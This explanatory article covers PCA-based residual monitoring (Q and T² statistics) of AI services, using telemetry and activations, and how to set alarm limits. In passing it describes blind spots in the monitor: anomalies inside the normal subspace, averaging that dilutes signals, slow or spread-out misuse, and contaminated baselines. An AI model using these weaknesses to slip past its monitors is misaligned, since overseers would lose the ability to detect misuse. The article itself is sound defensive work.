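# Subspace residual monitoring of deployed AI systems and the problem of contaminated baselines

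## What residual-based monitoring is

Subspace residual monitoring is a statistical method for detecting when a system departs from its own past behaviour. An operator gathers a baseline, a set of past observations presumed normal, and estimates from it which measurements rise and fall together. A program then compares each new observation with this pattern and raises an alarm when the mismatch passes a limit. Statisticians developed the method for weapons testing and industrial quality control, and network engineers later applied it to internet traffic. Its use on AI systems is more recent. In that setting, an observation can consist of telemetry (measurements of use and behaviour, such as request rates, tokens, tool calls and errors) or activations (the vectors of numbers that a neural network computes internally while processing an input). The algebra is the same in all these settings,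 but the theory and most of the practical experience come from factories and networks. Results from those settings apply to an AI system only to the extent that its data have a similar shape.

Suppose an account uses an AI assistant that can call tools to run code or search the web. In a quiet hour, the account sends 30 requests and the assistant makes 20 tool calls. In a busy hour, there are 70 requests and 40 tool calls. Then one hour there are 30 requests but 50 tool calls. The account has had hours with 30 requests and hours with 50 tool calls, but never both at once, so separate limits on the two counts would not flag this hour. Taken together, the counts can show that the hour breaks the earlier relation between requests and tool calls, and by how much, but not why. The user may have given the assistant one long programming job, or someone may have stolen the account's key and used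 it in a script.

### Principal components, worked by hand

An observation is a vector, which is an ordered list of numbers. In this example it is (30, 50), with requests first. Real telemetry vectors might have dozens of entries and activation vectors thousands, but two entries are enough to do the arithmetic on paper. The baseline is five invented hours, far fewer than anyone should use in practice: (30, 20), (40, 10), (50, 30), (60, 50) and (70, 40).

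The mean is (50, 30). Subtracting it from each hour leaves the deviations (−20, −10), (−10, −20), (0, 0), (10, 20) and (20, 10). The variance of a measurement is the sum of its squared deviations divided by one less than the number of observations, which gives 1,000/4 = 250 for requests and the same for tool calls. The covariance uses the products of the paired deviations instead of the squares, which gives 800/4 = 200. A positive covariance means the two counts tend to be high together and low together. Dividing the covariance by 250 gives the correlation, 0.8.

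Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which the deviations vary most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variance, and so on until there are as many directions as measurements. Along a direction (a, b) with a² + b² = 1, the variance of the data is 250a² + 250b² + 2 × 200ab = 250 + 400ab. The product ab is largest, at ½, when a and b are equal, so the first principal component is the direction in which both counts rise together, and its variance is 450. The second is the perpendicular direction, in which one count rises as the other falls. There ab is −½ and the variance is 50. The first component therefore accounts for 90% of the baseline's total variance.

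The two directions are always at 45 degrees to the axes when the two measurements are correlated and have unit variance. *A New Approach to Multivariate Statistical Process Control* (Yamanaka, Namba and colleagues, 2024) works out this general case while designing a monitor for a wastewater plant. For a positive correlation r, the variances along the two directions are 1 + r and 1 − r. With r = 0.8, they are 1.8 and 0.2, the same nine-to-one ratio. Rescaling to unit variance is also the usual first step with real data, because otherwise a measurement with large numerical values, such as a token count, would dominate the first component.

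### The residual, Q and T²

The monitor keeps the first k components, and the space they span is the normal subspace. In the example, k is 1 and the normal subspace is a line. With more measurements, it is a plane or the equivalent in higher dimensions. Lieftucht, Kruger and Irwin, in *Improved Diagnosis of Sensor Faults Using Multivariate Statistics* (2004), simulate ten sensors whose readings are combinations of only five random quantities plus a little noise, so normal readings stay close to a five-dimensional plane inside a ten-dimensional space. The method needs such correlations because if every measurement varied independently and by the same amount, no direction would be less normal than another.

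Let z be an observation's deviation from the baseline mean. It splits in exactly one way into a part inside the normal subspace and a part perpendicular to it, the residual e. The dot product of z with each retained component vᵢ, a unit vector, is the score tᵢ, which measures how far the observation lies along that component. The sum of the vectors tᵢvᵢ is the part inside the subspace, and subtracting it from z leaves e. In matrix form, with the retained components as the columns of P, the part inside the subspace is PPᵀz and e = z − PPᵀz.

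Each part has its own summary number:

- Q = e₁² + e₂² + … + eₘ², the squared length of the residual over all m measurements. Many authors call it the squared prediction error, or SPE.
- T² = t₁²/λ₁ + … + tₖ²/λₖ, where λᵢ is the variance of the baseline along component i. This is Hotelling's T², the squared distance from the mean inside the normal subspace, with each direction scaled by its variance.

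Because of the division in T², a given distance adds less to the total along a direction in which the baseline varies widely. Q does not scale distances this way. The table shows T² and Q for the baseline and for two new hours.

| Hour | Requests | Tool calls | Deviation from mean | Q | T² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five baseline hours | 30 to 70 | 10 to 50 | up to 20 either way | at most 50 | at most 1 |
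| Few requests, many tool calls | 30 | 50 | (−20, +20) | 800 | 0 |
| Both counts far up | 110 | 90 | (+60, +60) | 0 | 16 |

The hour with 30 requests and 50 tool calls has a score of (−20 + 20)/√2 = 0 on the first component. All of its deviation is residual, and Q is 20² + 20² = 800, sixteen times the largest value in the baseline. T² is exactly zero. A monitor with T² alone would rate this hour as perfectly average. The hour with 110 requests and 90 tool calls is the reverse case. Its two counts keep the usual relation, so the residual vanishes, but its score is 120/√2, about 85, and T² comes to 7,200/450 = 16, again sixteen times the baseline maximum. (Simple limits on each count would probably have flagged this second hour too, since both counts are nearly four standard deviations above their means. It is the first hour that justifies the extra machinery.)

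Practitioners therefore run both statistics. But Yamanaka and colleagues thought the distinction between them unhelpful to plant operators, so they divided each statistic by its alarm limit, averaged the two ratios and converted the result to a single index between 0 and 1, with the alarm at 0.5.

### Fitting on a baseline, then monitoring

The method has two stages, fitting and monitoring. In fitting, the operator computes the mean, the components and their variances from the baseline, decides how many components to keep, and sets an alarm limit for each statistic based on the baseline's variances and an acceptable false alarm rate. In monitoring, the program applies these values to observations outside the baseline. Each new observation takes a few multiplications to check, and the model stays the same until someone refits it.

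Industrial statisticians call the two situations Phase I and Phase II. *Statistical Details for Individual Observations* (2025), part of the manual for the statistics program JMP, distinguishes them by the source of the control limits. A Phase I chart's limits come from the same data that the chart displays, while a Phase II chart's limits come from a separate historical data set. An odd observation therefore affects the limits used to detect it in Phase I, but not in Phase II unless the historical data already contained something like it.

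### From bombsights to network traffic

T² entered quality control through wartime bombsight testing. Hotelling's *A Generalized T Test and Measure of Multivariate Dispersion* (1951) gives the mathematics behind a study of that testing, the main part of which he had published in 1947. Crews dropped sample bombs, and each bomb had two errors, one along the line of flight and one across it. The testers needed a rule for which combinations of the two errors counted as defective. A circle around the target fitted poorly, because the errors across the line of flight were distinctly larger and the normal bombs formed an ellipse.

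Hotelling compared a circle and an ellipse that each contain 99 percent of normal bombs. The ellipse follows a line of equal probability density, so it covers the places where normal bombs fall most densely and has a smaller area. A faulty bombsight scatters bombs widely, and the share that lands inside either region by chance is roughly proportional to the region's area. Fewer faulty bombs therefore land inside the ellipse, while the false alarm rate is the same. Setting a limit on T² defines this ellipse. Hotelling claimed the advantage for a very wide class of defects, but not for all of them. One exception is a defect that pushes bombs only along the ellipse's long axis.

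Hotelling's T² used every direction in the data, and with it both of the odd hours above score 16 (800/50 and 7,200/450). This works well with two measurements, but with fifty strongly correlated ones, some of the variances are close to zero, and dividing by them inflates small amounts of noise into alarms. PCA, which the SAS manual *The MVPMODEL Procedure* traces to Pearson in 1901 and Hotelling in 1933, made it possible to keep T² for the large components and test the remainder separately. Jackson and Mudholkar supplied that separate test in *Control Procedures for Residuals Associated with Principal Component Analysis* (1979), with one procedure for judging the residual of a single observation and another for a group. They assumed that the true covariances are known, which they considered reasonable for many quality control applications, but this is a stronger assumption for a service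 whose users keep changing.

In 2004, Lakhina, Crovella and Diot's *Diagnosing Network-Wide Traffic Anomalies* extended the method from factories to computer networks. The problem resembles that of the account with too many tool calls. A sudden surge in traffic between two cities crosses several links of a network, but each link carries so much other traffic that the surge is hard to see even in a plot. The researchers used two week-long records from Sprint's European backbone (49 links) and one from Abilene, an American academic network (41 links). Each record gave the traffic on every link over 1,008 ten-minute intervals. Three or four components captured the vast majority of the variance, and the first two followed the daily traffic pattern common to all links. The researchers put four components in the normal subspace and raised an alarm on Q alone, with a limit meant to flag one normal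 interval in a thousand.

To score the method, the researchers needed a list of real anomalies. They made one by running a Fourier filter over separate records of the traffic between each pair of sites, which the monitor never used, and picking out the largest spikes. The monitor flagged all nine in the first Sprint week, with one false alarm among 999 normal intervals. It flagged seven of eleven in the second week with no false alarms, and five of six on Abilene with ten false alarms in 1,002 normal intervals. Against a second list, made with a smoothing method, it flagged four of five, three of four and two of three on the same datasets. The researchers also inserted artificial spikes at every time of day. The monitor flagged 93 percent of the large ones on Sprint and 90 percent on Abilene, and 15 and 5 percent of spikes just too small to matter. When the researchers applied the Fourier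 filter and the smoothing method directly to the link data, one link at a time, no threshold gave high detection without many false alarms. This comparison is the paper's best evidence that the information needed to detect anomalies lies in the relations between measurements.

The evaluation included few real anomalies, and its reference lists came from other detectors, with known errors left in. It was also a Phase I exercise, since the components came from the same week of data that the monitor searched for anomalies. For live use, Lakhina and colleagues proposed fitting the components occasionally and applying them to new traffic, citing earlier work that found them reasonably stable from week to week.

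They also noted that the method cannot detect an anomaly, however large, that pushes observations in a direction wholly inside the normal subspace, because the residual and Q do not change. They thought perfect alignment very unlikely, but partial alignment is common. If an anomaly moves observations by a distance f in some direction, detection is certain once f exceeds 2δ/s, where δ² is the alarm limit on Q and s is the share of a unit step in that direction that ends up in the residual. The smaller s is, the larger the anomaly must be to guarantee detection. Since the leading components follow whatever varies most, a spike of a given size was harder to detect in the large, variable traffic flows than in the small ones.

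### Anomaly, misuse and contamination

A high Q or T² means only that an observation is unlike the baseline. Lakhina and colleagues count denial-of-service attacks, misconfigured routers and the after-effects of routing policy changes all as anomalies, whether malicious or unintentional. One of the test cases at the wastewater plant was a broken sludge collector, which an operator noticed about a day later. On an AI service, harmless causes would include a new product launch or a customer who has just automated a report. An alarm is therefore a reason to look at an account, but it doesn't by itself establish misuse. A more serious problem for catching abuse is that both statistics stay low when a person extracts dangerous instructions at an ordinary pace and with an ordinary number of tool calls, because the resulting telemetry is ordinary too.

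Residual-based monitoring assumes that the baseline represents normal behavior. A baseline is contaminated when it includes anomalous observations, whether accidentally or deliberately, and the fit treats them as normal. The contamination fraction, ε, is the share of baseline observations that are anomalous. Going by the Fourier list, 9 of the 1,008 observations in the first Sprint week were anomalous, so ε was about 0.9 percent. The monitor still found all nine spikes, but a larger or more concentrated share of anomalies can shift the fitted components towards them.

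Concern about contaminated baselines dates from the start of the method, when Hotelling told his readers to remove any bombs known to be defective from the initial sample before estimating anything from it. Bisheh, Moradi and colleagues (2026) followed the same rule in *A Data-Driven Framework for Unsupervised Monitoring of Transmission Systems*, where they built a T² monitor from the test records of 502 gearboxes at Ford. They first removed the 12 that had failed inspection, because faulty units could bias the model of a healthy one. They later removed another 85, after plots showed a second cluster with an almost constant pressure signal that Ford had not expected. Ford had an inspection result for each gearbox and engineers who could say what the pressure should look like, but the logs of an AI service have no label for misuse that nobody noticed.

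## Choosing what to record from an AI system

Every observation in Ford's baseline was one gearbox on one test stand, so the engineers never had to decide where an observation began or ended. An AI service produces an unbroken stream of messages, tool calls and results from many accounts at once. Before fitting a model, the operator has to divide this stream into observations and choose the numbers that describe each one. These choices limit what the monitor can detect, because an anomaly that changes none of the recorded numbers cannot change Q or T².

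### The unit of observation

The smallest practical unit is a single message. An agent step is one call to the model, plus any tool call it leads to and the result. A session is a whole conversation or task, and an account-hour is everything one account does in an hour.

A message-level monitor can flag one enormous prompt as soon as it arrives, but it detects repetition poorly. If an agent runs the same ordinary search forty times, the log contains forty ordinary observations. *TRACER* scores uncertainty over entire conversations to address this weakness, since methods that check one response at a time miss loops and failures of coordination with the user. A session-level record shows the forty searches as a count of forty, but three strange steps in a session of three hundred barely change its averages, and its totals are complete only when the session ends. An account-hour record combines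 sessions under the same account, which helps detect stolen keys and scripted use, but it mixes misuse with any harmless work the account did in that hour.

Someone who spreads requests over fifty accounts can keep every account-hour ordinary. Detecting this may require arranging the data differently. Lakhina and colleagues treated each ten-minute interval for a whole network as one observation, with one measurement per link. Similarly, each interval for the whole AI service can be one observation, with one measurement per account, so that PCA can identify which accounts rise and fall together. The number of measurements then grows with the number of accounts. Ding and Kolaczyk (2011) addressed this problem for internet traffic in *A Compressed PCA Subspace Method for Anomaly Detection in High-Dimensional Data*. Earlier monitors had mostly used totals for metropolitan areas, while a monitor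 of individual addresses might have to handle 2³² of them. Coarser totals reduce the number of measurements, but Ringberg's experiments on network traffic showed that the level of aggregation affects what PCA detects.

An operator who is unsure can log individual steps and add them up later if each record identifies its session and account. In *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, a survey of 90 studies, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) count a system as logging whole runs only if it ties several events to the same run, so isolated records of model and tool calls do not qualify.

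### Telemetry or activations

Anyone who operates a service can collect telemetry, even if another company hosts the model, but recording activations requires access to the model's internals. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) builds monitors from telemetry alone and concedes that activations are better than telemetry for an operator who has the model's weights.

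Activations can be only slightly more informative than surface statistics, such as the model's uncertainty about the next token. *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) compares the two for predicting whether a model's chain of reasoning will fail to converge. It uses AUROC, the probability that a random anomaly scores above a random normal observation, where 0.5 is chance. Across nine points in the reasoning, the AUROC of classifiers trained on activations averaged 0.035 higher than that of classifiers trained on surface statistics. The largest gap, 0.074, came after only 50 tokens, when the activation classifier reached 0.615. No single gap was statistically significant, and a test over all nine gave p = 0.063. Both kinds of classifier were trained on labelled outcomes, so the comparison might come out differently for a subspace monitor,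 which has no labels.

### Turning logs into measurements

A reasonable starting set for an account-hour would be the numbers of requests, input tokens, output tokens, tool calls, distinct tools, retries and refusals, plus the share of tool calls that fail. Wang and colleagues note that agent logs can also record latency, cost and permissions. For attacks, *SoK* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026), a review of agent security, proposes rates that an operator can compute from an agent's traces, such as an unsafe action rate and an out-of-role action rate. It also lists loops, abnormally long outputs and excessive retrieval as forms of resource abuse, all of which are easy to count. However, an unsafe action rate needs a rule for what is unsafe, which brings back some of the labelling that residual monitoring otherwise avoids.

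Raw counts mostly measure how busy an account is. Dividing one count by another gives a rate that removes the effect of volume. In the five-hour baseline of requests and tool calls, tool calls per request ranged from 0.25 to 0.83, while the hour with 30 requests and 50 tool calls had a rate of 1.67. A limit on this rate alone would have caught that hour without PCA. But the hour with 110 requests and 90 tool calls had a rate of 0.82, inside the normal range, so a monitor that used only rates would miss the surge. Recording volume alongside rates is safer. Rates from small counts are also erratic, since a single request with three tool calls gives a rate of 3.0.

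Logarithms help with quantities that range over several powers of ten. On a log scale, an account that goes from 1,000 tokens to 2,000 moves by the same amount as one that goes from 100,000 to 200,000, so doubling produces the same residual in a quiet account as in a busy one. On the raw scale, the large account would dominate the baseline's variance. Since the log of zero is undefined, counts are usually transformed with log(1 + x).

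Standardisation subtracts the baseline mean from each measurement and divides by the baseline standard deviation. The operator must store and reuse both values, because if they were recomputed from new data, a burst of misuse could increase the standard deviation and so appear less unusual. Rare events need particular care. If the service denies a permission in one hour out of a thousand, the standard deviation of this yes-or-no measurement is about 0.032, so one denial lies more than 31 standard deviations from the mean and can add almost 1,000 to Q by itself. Unless every denial deserves an alarm, the operator should count denials over a longer window.

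The length of the window matters for other measurements too. For an account that makes about 60 requests an hour, twenty extra requests in one minute are twenty times the usual number for a minute, but they raise the hourly count by only a third. Slow misuse is easier to detect over a long window. Five extra requests an hour are within the ordinary variation of the hourly count, whose standard deviation is nearly 8 if requests arrive independently. Over a week they add 840 to a total of about 10,000, which is more than eight standard deviations of the weekly count. An operator can run a short and a long window side by side and accept two sets of false alarms.

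### A telemetry vector for agents

Dubey's August 2026 study gives a practical example of such a vector. It covers 2,823 agent runs in 25 datasets, with three small open models and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The anomalies are failures, most of them deliberately injected: loops, cascades of tool errors, drift from the goal and corrupted content. None are misuse by a user, although a loop looks much the same in telemetry whether or not a user caused it.

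Each agent step is recorded as a vector, which has 43 entries in its basic form. Thirty-two encode the step's text by hashing its three-character sequences, which requires no language model. Four summarise how surprising the model's tokens were, and the remaining seven record the action's type, log latency and output length, and whether it produced an error. Dubey then appended tool results to the text so that corrupted results would affect the encoding. Eight measures of behaviour, such as retries and similarity to the original task, brought the total to 51 entries. Nine measures of content, such as whether a tool result is validly formatted and how far it differs from the query, brought it to 60.

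Adding the content measures raised detection from 27 to 58 percent on 313 runs with corrupted content, and from 74 to 79 percent on 561 runs with faults in behaviour, using the best method for combining scores. Removing the four measures of token surprise did not change the main monitor's AUROC. Building the full vector took a median of 674 microseconds per step and scoring it took about 200, for a total of under a millisecond.

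One of Dubey's monitors adds up the prediction errors of a small recurrent network over successive steps, and another uses the Mahalanobis distance, which is the square root of T² with every direction kept. None of the monitors uses Q, so the results bear more on the choice of features than on the accuracy of a subspace monitor. Some of the design would still carry over. Dubey scores the text, token and action entries separately and raises the alarm on the largest score, because averaging over all entries dilutes a shift in only four of them. Q has a similar problem because it sums over all measurements. The comparison between the two monitors also shows when scoring one step at a time is not enough. The recurrent monitor's advantage in detection was 9 percentage points when at most three steps followed the start of the fault, and 40 points when nine or more did.

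In *Trajectory Guard*, Advani found that standard unsupervised detectors used to check agents' plans reached F1 scores of at most 0.69 (F1 combines precision and recall, with a maximum of 1). Advani attributes this to their failure to capture the meaning and order of steps. PCA on single steps also ignores order, unless a feature such as the number of repeats encodes it.

### Layer, token and scale

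A language model passes each token's vector through a stack of layers, each of which adds to it. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream, which is unrelated to the residual e. Phi-3.5-Vision, one of the open models that Azov, Rivlin and Shtar (2026) tested in *SALLIE*, has 32 text layers, each with a vector of 3,072 numbers per token. At two bytes per number, the vectors from all 32 layers take up almost 200 megabytes for a 1,000-token prompt, while a single vector from one layer takes up 6 kilobytes.

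*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), which describes misuse detectors at Google DeepMind, uses a layer from the middle of the model. No single depth seems to suit every model, though. Azov and colleagues searched for the range of layers with the lowest miss rate under a cap on false alarms. For text, the best range was the first half of Gemma-3 and of Phi-3.5 but the second half of SmolVLM2, a smaller model. For images, the best range in Gemma-3 was the second half. The best number of PCA dimensions for text varied from 64 to 512, while images worked best without PCA. The search used more than 5,000 labelled attacks. An operator with only presumed-normal logs would have to assemble a small test set of known misuse or monitor several layers.

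For a text of T tokens with vectors h₁ to h_T, the two common summaries are the last vector, h_T, and the average, (h₁ + … + h_T)/T. The last vector can draw on everything before it, and the model uses it to predict what comes next. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) tries both at every layer, because deeper models may spread a signal over many positions. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) compares summaries over 20 domains with labelled examples. The mean AUROC was 0.952 for the last token, 0.932 for the average over the response alone, 0.885 for the highest-scoring token, and 0.853 for the average over all tokens. Azov and colleagues found averaging unusable on text, with false alarm rates above 0.8 on both models they tried. On images in Gemma-3, averaging did slightly better overall than the last token, and it caught about three quarters of a set of 140 injected instructions that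 the last-token detector had all missed.

Averaging is riskiest with long inputs. If 10 tokens out of 1,000 shift in a residual direction, the average moves by a hundredth of the shift. Because Q squares the residual, the shift then contributes a ten-thousandth of what it would without averaging. Kramár and colleagues countered this dilution by taking the highest token score, or by averaging within windows of ten tokens and taking the highest window average. In an unsupervised monitor, taking a maximum makes false alarms more likely on long normal prompts, because they have more chances to exceed the limit than short ones.

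Most of these detectors score a token with a weighted sum of its activations, as in the formulas of *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025). *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) scores every token and then averages the scores, but averaging the activation vectors first would give the same result. The order matters for Q, because if two tokens have residuals e and −e, both have the same large Q but their average has no residual. It is therefore better to fit the model to single tokens, compute Q for each token, and then combine the results.

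Activations also need centring, which means subtracting the baseline mean vector. Without centring, the first principal component would mostly point along any large constant offset the activations share. Whitening also divides the data along each principal component by the standard deviation along that component, so that every direction has a variance of 1. PCA can't identify meaningful components in fully whitened data, because no direction varies more than another. T² already whitens the data inside the normal subspace. Whitening every direction and measuring the length of the result gives the Mahalanobis distance, which gives the most weight to the directions with the smallest and worst-estimated variances.

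### Thousands of dimensions, few observations

A covariance matrix of m measurements has m(m + 1)/2 distinct entries, which is 946 for Dubey's basic vector and 4.7 million for an activation vector of 3,072 numbers. With n observations, at most n − 1 directions can have nonzero estimated variance. If the baseline is 500 prompts, 499 components reproduce it perfectly, so Q is zero for every prompt in the baseline and positive for almost any new prompt, even a normal one. Keeping fewer components reduces this effect but does not remove it.

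Shrinkage is a partial remedy. It replaces the estimated covariance S with (1 − a)S + avI, where I is the identity matrix, v is the average variance and a is a number between 0 and 1. This lowers large variances and raises small ones, which stabilises T² and the Mahalanobis distance. But this kind of shrinkage leaves the principal components unchanged, so each observation keeps the same Q for a given k, and a badly estimated normal subspace is not corrected.

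Ding and Kolaczyk compress the data before PCA instead. They multiply the l original measurements by a random matrix to get p random mixtures of them, and compute Q from these. Random mixing roughly preserves lengths and distances and also hides the original values, which was their second motive. Their theory assumes normally distributed data with large variances in a few directions and a variance of 1 in all others. The large variances must exceed 1 + √c, where c = l/p is the compression ratio. Under these conditions, compression changes the mean of Q by at most a constant and multiplies its variance by about c + 1. The results still hold when the covariance is estimated from at least p observations, so 500 prompts would be enough for 500 compressed dimensions.

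The larger variance makes anomalies harder to detect. In an example with 10,000 measurements, 30 retained components and a 5 percent false alarm rate, an anomaly shifts one residual direction by 30 standard deviations. By Ding and Kolaczyk's approximation, detection is almost certain without compression but has a probability of about 41 percent after compression to 500 numbers. Their simulations support the variance formula at this level of compression, where the predicted factor was 21 and the measured factor was 20.9. At 100 numbers, the prediction was 101 and the measured factor was 96.2. The smallest of the five large variances in that case was 10, below the required 11, which may explain part of the gap. On archived internet traffic, they report almost 70 percent of the uncompressed method's power at reasonable compression. The formulas are only a rough guide for activations, whose variances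 may tail off gradually instead of levelling out.

### One baseline or several

Dubey calibrated a monitor on healthy runs of Qwen2.5 7B and applied it to Llama 3.1 8B, with the same tasks, tools and plan for injecting faults. AUROC was 0.527, about chance, and 75 percent of the healthy Llama runs set off an alarm. After recalibration on Llama's own healthy runs, AUROC rose to 0.885, so the faults were detectable. Normal Llama steps were probably so far from the Qwen baseline that faults barely stood out. AUROC was also at chance when the monitor was transferred from the 7B to the 3B version of Qwen, but recalibration there reached only 0.556, so faults may simply be hard to detect in the 3B runs.

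This leaves one clean comparison between two small models. Another of Dubey's tests, on a collection of agent runs from a different project called AFTraj-2K, had a milder result. The unchanged monitor still ranked failed runs above healthy ones, with an AUROC of 0.745, but its alarm limit did not carry over. At a limit meant to allow 5 percent false alarms, it detected only 4.8 percent of failures. Dubey concludes that a baseline must match the service in its tools, latency and temperature (the setting that controls randomness). Even with a matched baseline, the monitor flagged 36 percent of healthy runs at a temperature of 0.9. Dubey also dropped clock-based latency from the released version because it depends on the machine.

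A monitor that uses activations needs a separate baseline for each model. The three main models that Azov and colleagues tested have activation vectors of different lengths, and even vectors of equal length have no common coordinates across models. Updating a model can also require refitting. Some settings can still transfer. For Gemma-4, Azov and colleagues reused the layer range and PCA size chosen on other models. Resetting only the threshold then raised F1 by 0.17 on text, to 0.79, and by 0.30 on images, to 0.98.

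User groups that behave differently may need separate baselines. Suppose chat customers make few tool calls and programming agents make hundreds. In a shared baseline, this difference becomes a leading component, and a stolen chat account that starts to behave like a programming agent moves along that component with little change in Q. *SIGMA* (2025), a system for training models on new hardware, compares each machine with its peers as well as with its own past. This works because healthy machines that train one model in step have similar readings. Accounts don't share a workload in this way, so they have to be grouped by something stable, such as the product or the permitted tools. If users could change groups through their own settings, someone misusing the system could pick the most lenient baseline.

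With three models and eight user groups, a separate baseline for each pairing already means 24 baselines. Computing them is quick, since Dubey's recurrent monitor takes 1.7 seconds to fit, but collecting enough data can be difficult. Dubey needs 15 healthy runs per baseline, but an operator who wants to flag only one normal observation in a thousand needs several thousand normal observations just to check that rate. At 5,000 each, 24 baselines take 120,000 observations. Small baselines are also easier to contaminate. A hundred hours of misuse make up 0.1 percent of 100,000 pooled account-hours, but 2 percent of 5,000. One compromise is to subtract each group's mean and then pool the deviations to estimate the components, provided the measurements relate to each other in the same way in every group.

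An operator can often recognise a poor choice from the pattern of alarms or from a few test cases:

| Choice | Reason for it | Sign that it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Message or agent step as the unit | Quick alarms on single events | Reviewers find loops that raised no alarm |
| Session or account-hour as the unit | Repetition and volume show up | Known short incidents hardly change Q |
| Rates beside a measure of volume | They separate the type of use from the amount | Nearly idle accounts cause most alarms |
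| Logarithms | Proportional changes count equally | Without them, the largest accounts cause most alarms |
| Standardisation | Units no longer matter | One rare event makes up nearly all of Q |
| A middle layer | A common starting point | Test misuse stands out only at other layers |
| Last token | It can reflect the whole input | Harmless text added at the end hides test misuse |
| Highest token score | Short passages in long inputs still count | Alarms rise with the length of normal prompts |
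| Compression before PCA | Fewer observations are enough | Large test anomalies no longer raise alarms |
| One shared baseline | More data for the fit | One model or user group causes most alarms |

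## Fitting the normal subspace and setting alarm limits

After choosing the features, an operator has to decide how many principal components, k, to keep and where to set the two alarm limits. There are good formulas for the limits, but they depend on assumptions that often don't hold for real logs. There is no comparable formula for k, and network researchers have disagreed since 2007 about how much harm a poor choice does.

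### The steps

The operator first splits the baseline into a training set, for fitting the model, and a tuning set, for setting or checking the limits. Centofanti (2025), in *Statistical Process Monitoring based on Functional Data Analysis*, a review of industrial methods, recommends the split as a way to reduce the effects of estimation error. There are then six steps:

1. Centre: subtract each feature's training mean.
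2. Scale: divide each feature by its training standard deviation, unless all features have comparable units.
3. Decompose: compute the covariance matrix of the result, then its eigenvectors and eigenvalues. The eigenvectors are the principal components, and the eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂ and so on, in decreasing order, are the variances along them.
4. Choose k.
5. Compute Q and T² for the tuning observations, with the means, scales and components from the training set.
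6. Set a limit on each statistic so that normal observations exceed it at an acceptable rate α.

Scaling affects which anomalies the monitor finds. In *PCA-based Multivariate Statistical Network Monitoring for Anomaly Detection*, Camacho, Pérez-Villegas and colleagues compared centring alone with centring and scaling on two days of firewall and intrusion-detection logs, converted into 112 counts per minute. With centring alone, the minute with the highest T² had an unusual number of outgoing web connections, and the variances of the counts involved were in the millions. With scaling, the minute with the highest Q had a burst of high-priority privacy alerts, on counts whose reported variance was zero. Camacho and colleagues advise scaling first and then giving more weight to the features that matter most for security. A feature that never changed in training has a standard deviation of zero,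 so scaling can't divide by it. Dropping such features would have hidden the privacy alerts, but dividing the features by a small fixed number keeps them in the model.

Suppose an operator records six standardised features for every account-hour: the logarithms of requests, input tokens and output tokens, plus tool calls per request, retries and the share of tool calls that fail. The eigenvalues are 3.0, 1.8, 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. They add up to 6 because each standardised feature has a variance of 1. The operator keeps k = 2 components, which account for 80 percent of the variance.

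### The limit for Q

If the data are Gaussian, Q is a sum of squared normal variables, one for each discarded component, with the discarded eigenvalues as their variances. The limit depends on three sums over those eigenvalues:

- θ₁ = the sum of the λ
- θ₂ = the sum of the λ²
- θ₃ = the sum of the λ³

The mean of Q is θ₁ and its variance is 2θ₂. Its distribution has a long right tail, so a limit based on the normal distribution would be too low. Jackson and Mudholkar corrected for this by raising Q/θ₁ to a power h₀, chosen so that the result is close to normal:

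h₀ = 1 − 2θ₁θ₃/(3θ₂²)

Q limit = θ₁ × [1 + z√(2θ₂h₀²)/θ₁ + θ₂h₀(h₀ − 1)/θ₁²]^(1/h₀)

Here z is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability α, which is 2.326 for α = 1 percent.

In the example, the discarded eigenvalues are 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. These give θ₁ = 1.2, θ₂ = 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.50 and θ₃ = 0.252, so h₀ = 1 − 0.6048/0.75 = 0.1936. The bracketed term is 1 + 0.3753 − 0.0542 = 1.3211, and the limit is 1.2 × 1.3211^(1/0.1936), or about 5.06. Without the power transformation, the limit would be 1.2 + 2.326 × 1 = 3.53, and about 3 percent of normal hours would exceed it.

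Published versions of the formula differ, so checking an implementation against an example like this one is worthwhile. Lieftucht and colleagues print h₀ without squaring θ₂, which would lower the limit here to 4.07 and roughly double the false alarms. *The MVPMONITOR Procedure*, from SAS, sets both lower and upper limits on Q and assigns α/2 to each. With α at 1 percent, its upper limit here would be 5.90.

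A simpler alternative replaces the distribution of Q with a chi-square distribution multiplied by a constant g. The constant and the degrees of freedom h are chosen to match the mean and variance of Q:

g = variance/(2 × mean), h = 2 × mean²/variance

With a mean of 1.2 and a variance of 1.0, g is 0.417 and h is 2.88, which gives a 1 percent limit of about 4.63. The exact value for Gaussian data with these eigenvalues is about 4.80. The Jackson–Mudholkar limit therefore flags about 0.8 percent of normal hours and the chi-square limit about 1.2 percent. Either is close enough in practice. The chi-square limit has the advantage that the operator can compute it from the mean and variance of Q observed in the tuning set, without the estimated eigenvalues.

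Suppose that misuse moves an account-hour 4 units along the component with variance 0.2. If this component weights all six features equally, each feature changes by only 4/√6, or 1.6 standard deviations, which would not stand out on its own. But normal hours have a standard deviation of just 0.45 along this component, so the shift is almost nine standard deviations. The expected value of Q is 1.2 + 4² = 17.2, more than three times the limit. Ordinary variation would bring Q back under the limit of 5.06 in fewer than one in 20,000 such hours.

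### The limit for T²

With a very large baseline of Gaussian data, T² for a normal observation has a chi-square distribution with k degrees of freedom. For k = 2 and α = 1 percent, the limit is 9.21. A smaller baseline requires a higher limit, because the estimated mean and variances contain errors of their own. For a new observation and a training set of n observations, the limit is:

T² limit = [k(n² − 1)/(n(n − k))] × F

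F is the value exceeded with probability α in an F distribution with k and n − k degrees of freedom. In the example, the limit is 10.57 for n = 50 and 9.33 for n = 500.

The training observations need a different limit because they were used to calculate the mean and variances, and so tend to lie closer to the centre than new observations. Their limit is (n − 1)²/n times the corresponding value of a beta distribution with parameters k/2 and (n − k − 1)/2, which comes to 8.55 for n = 50. Bisheh and colleagues used this limit for their gearbox records because they were looking for anomalies in the data they had fitted. If an operator applied this limit to new account-hours, 2.3 percent of normal hours would raise an alarm instead of 1 percent.

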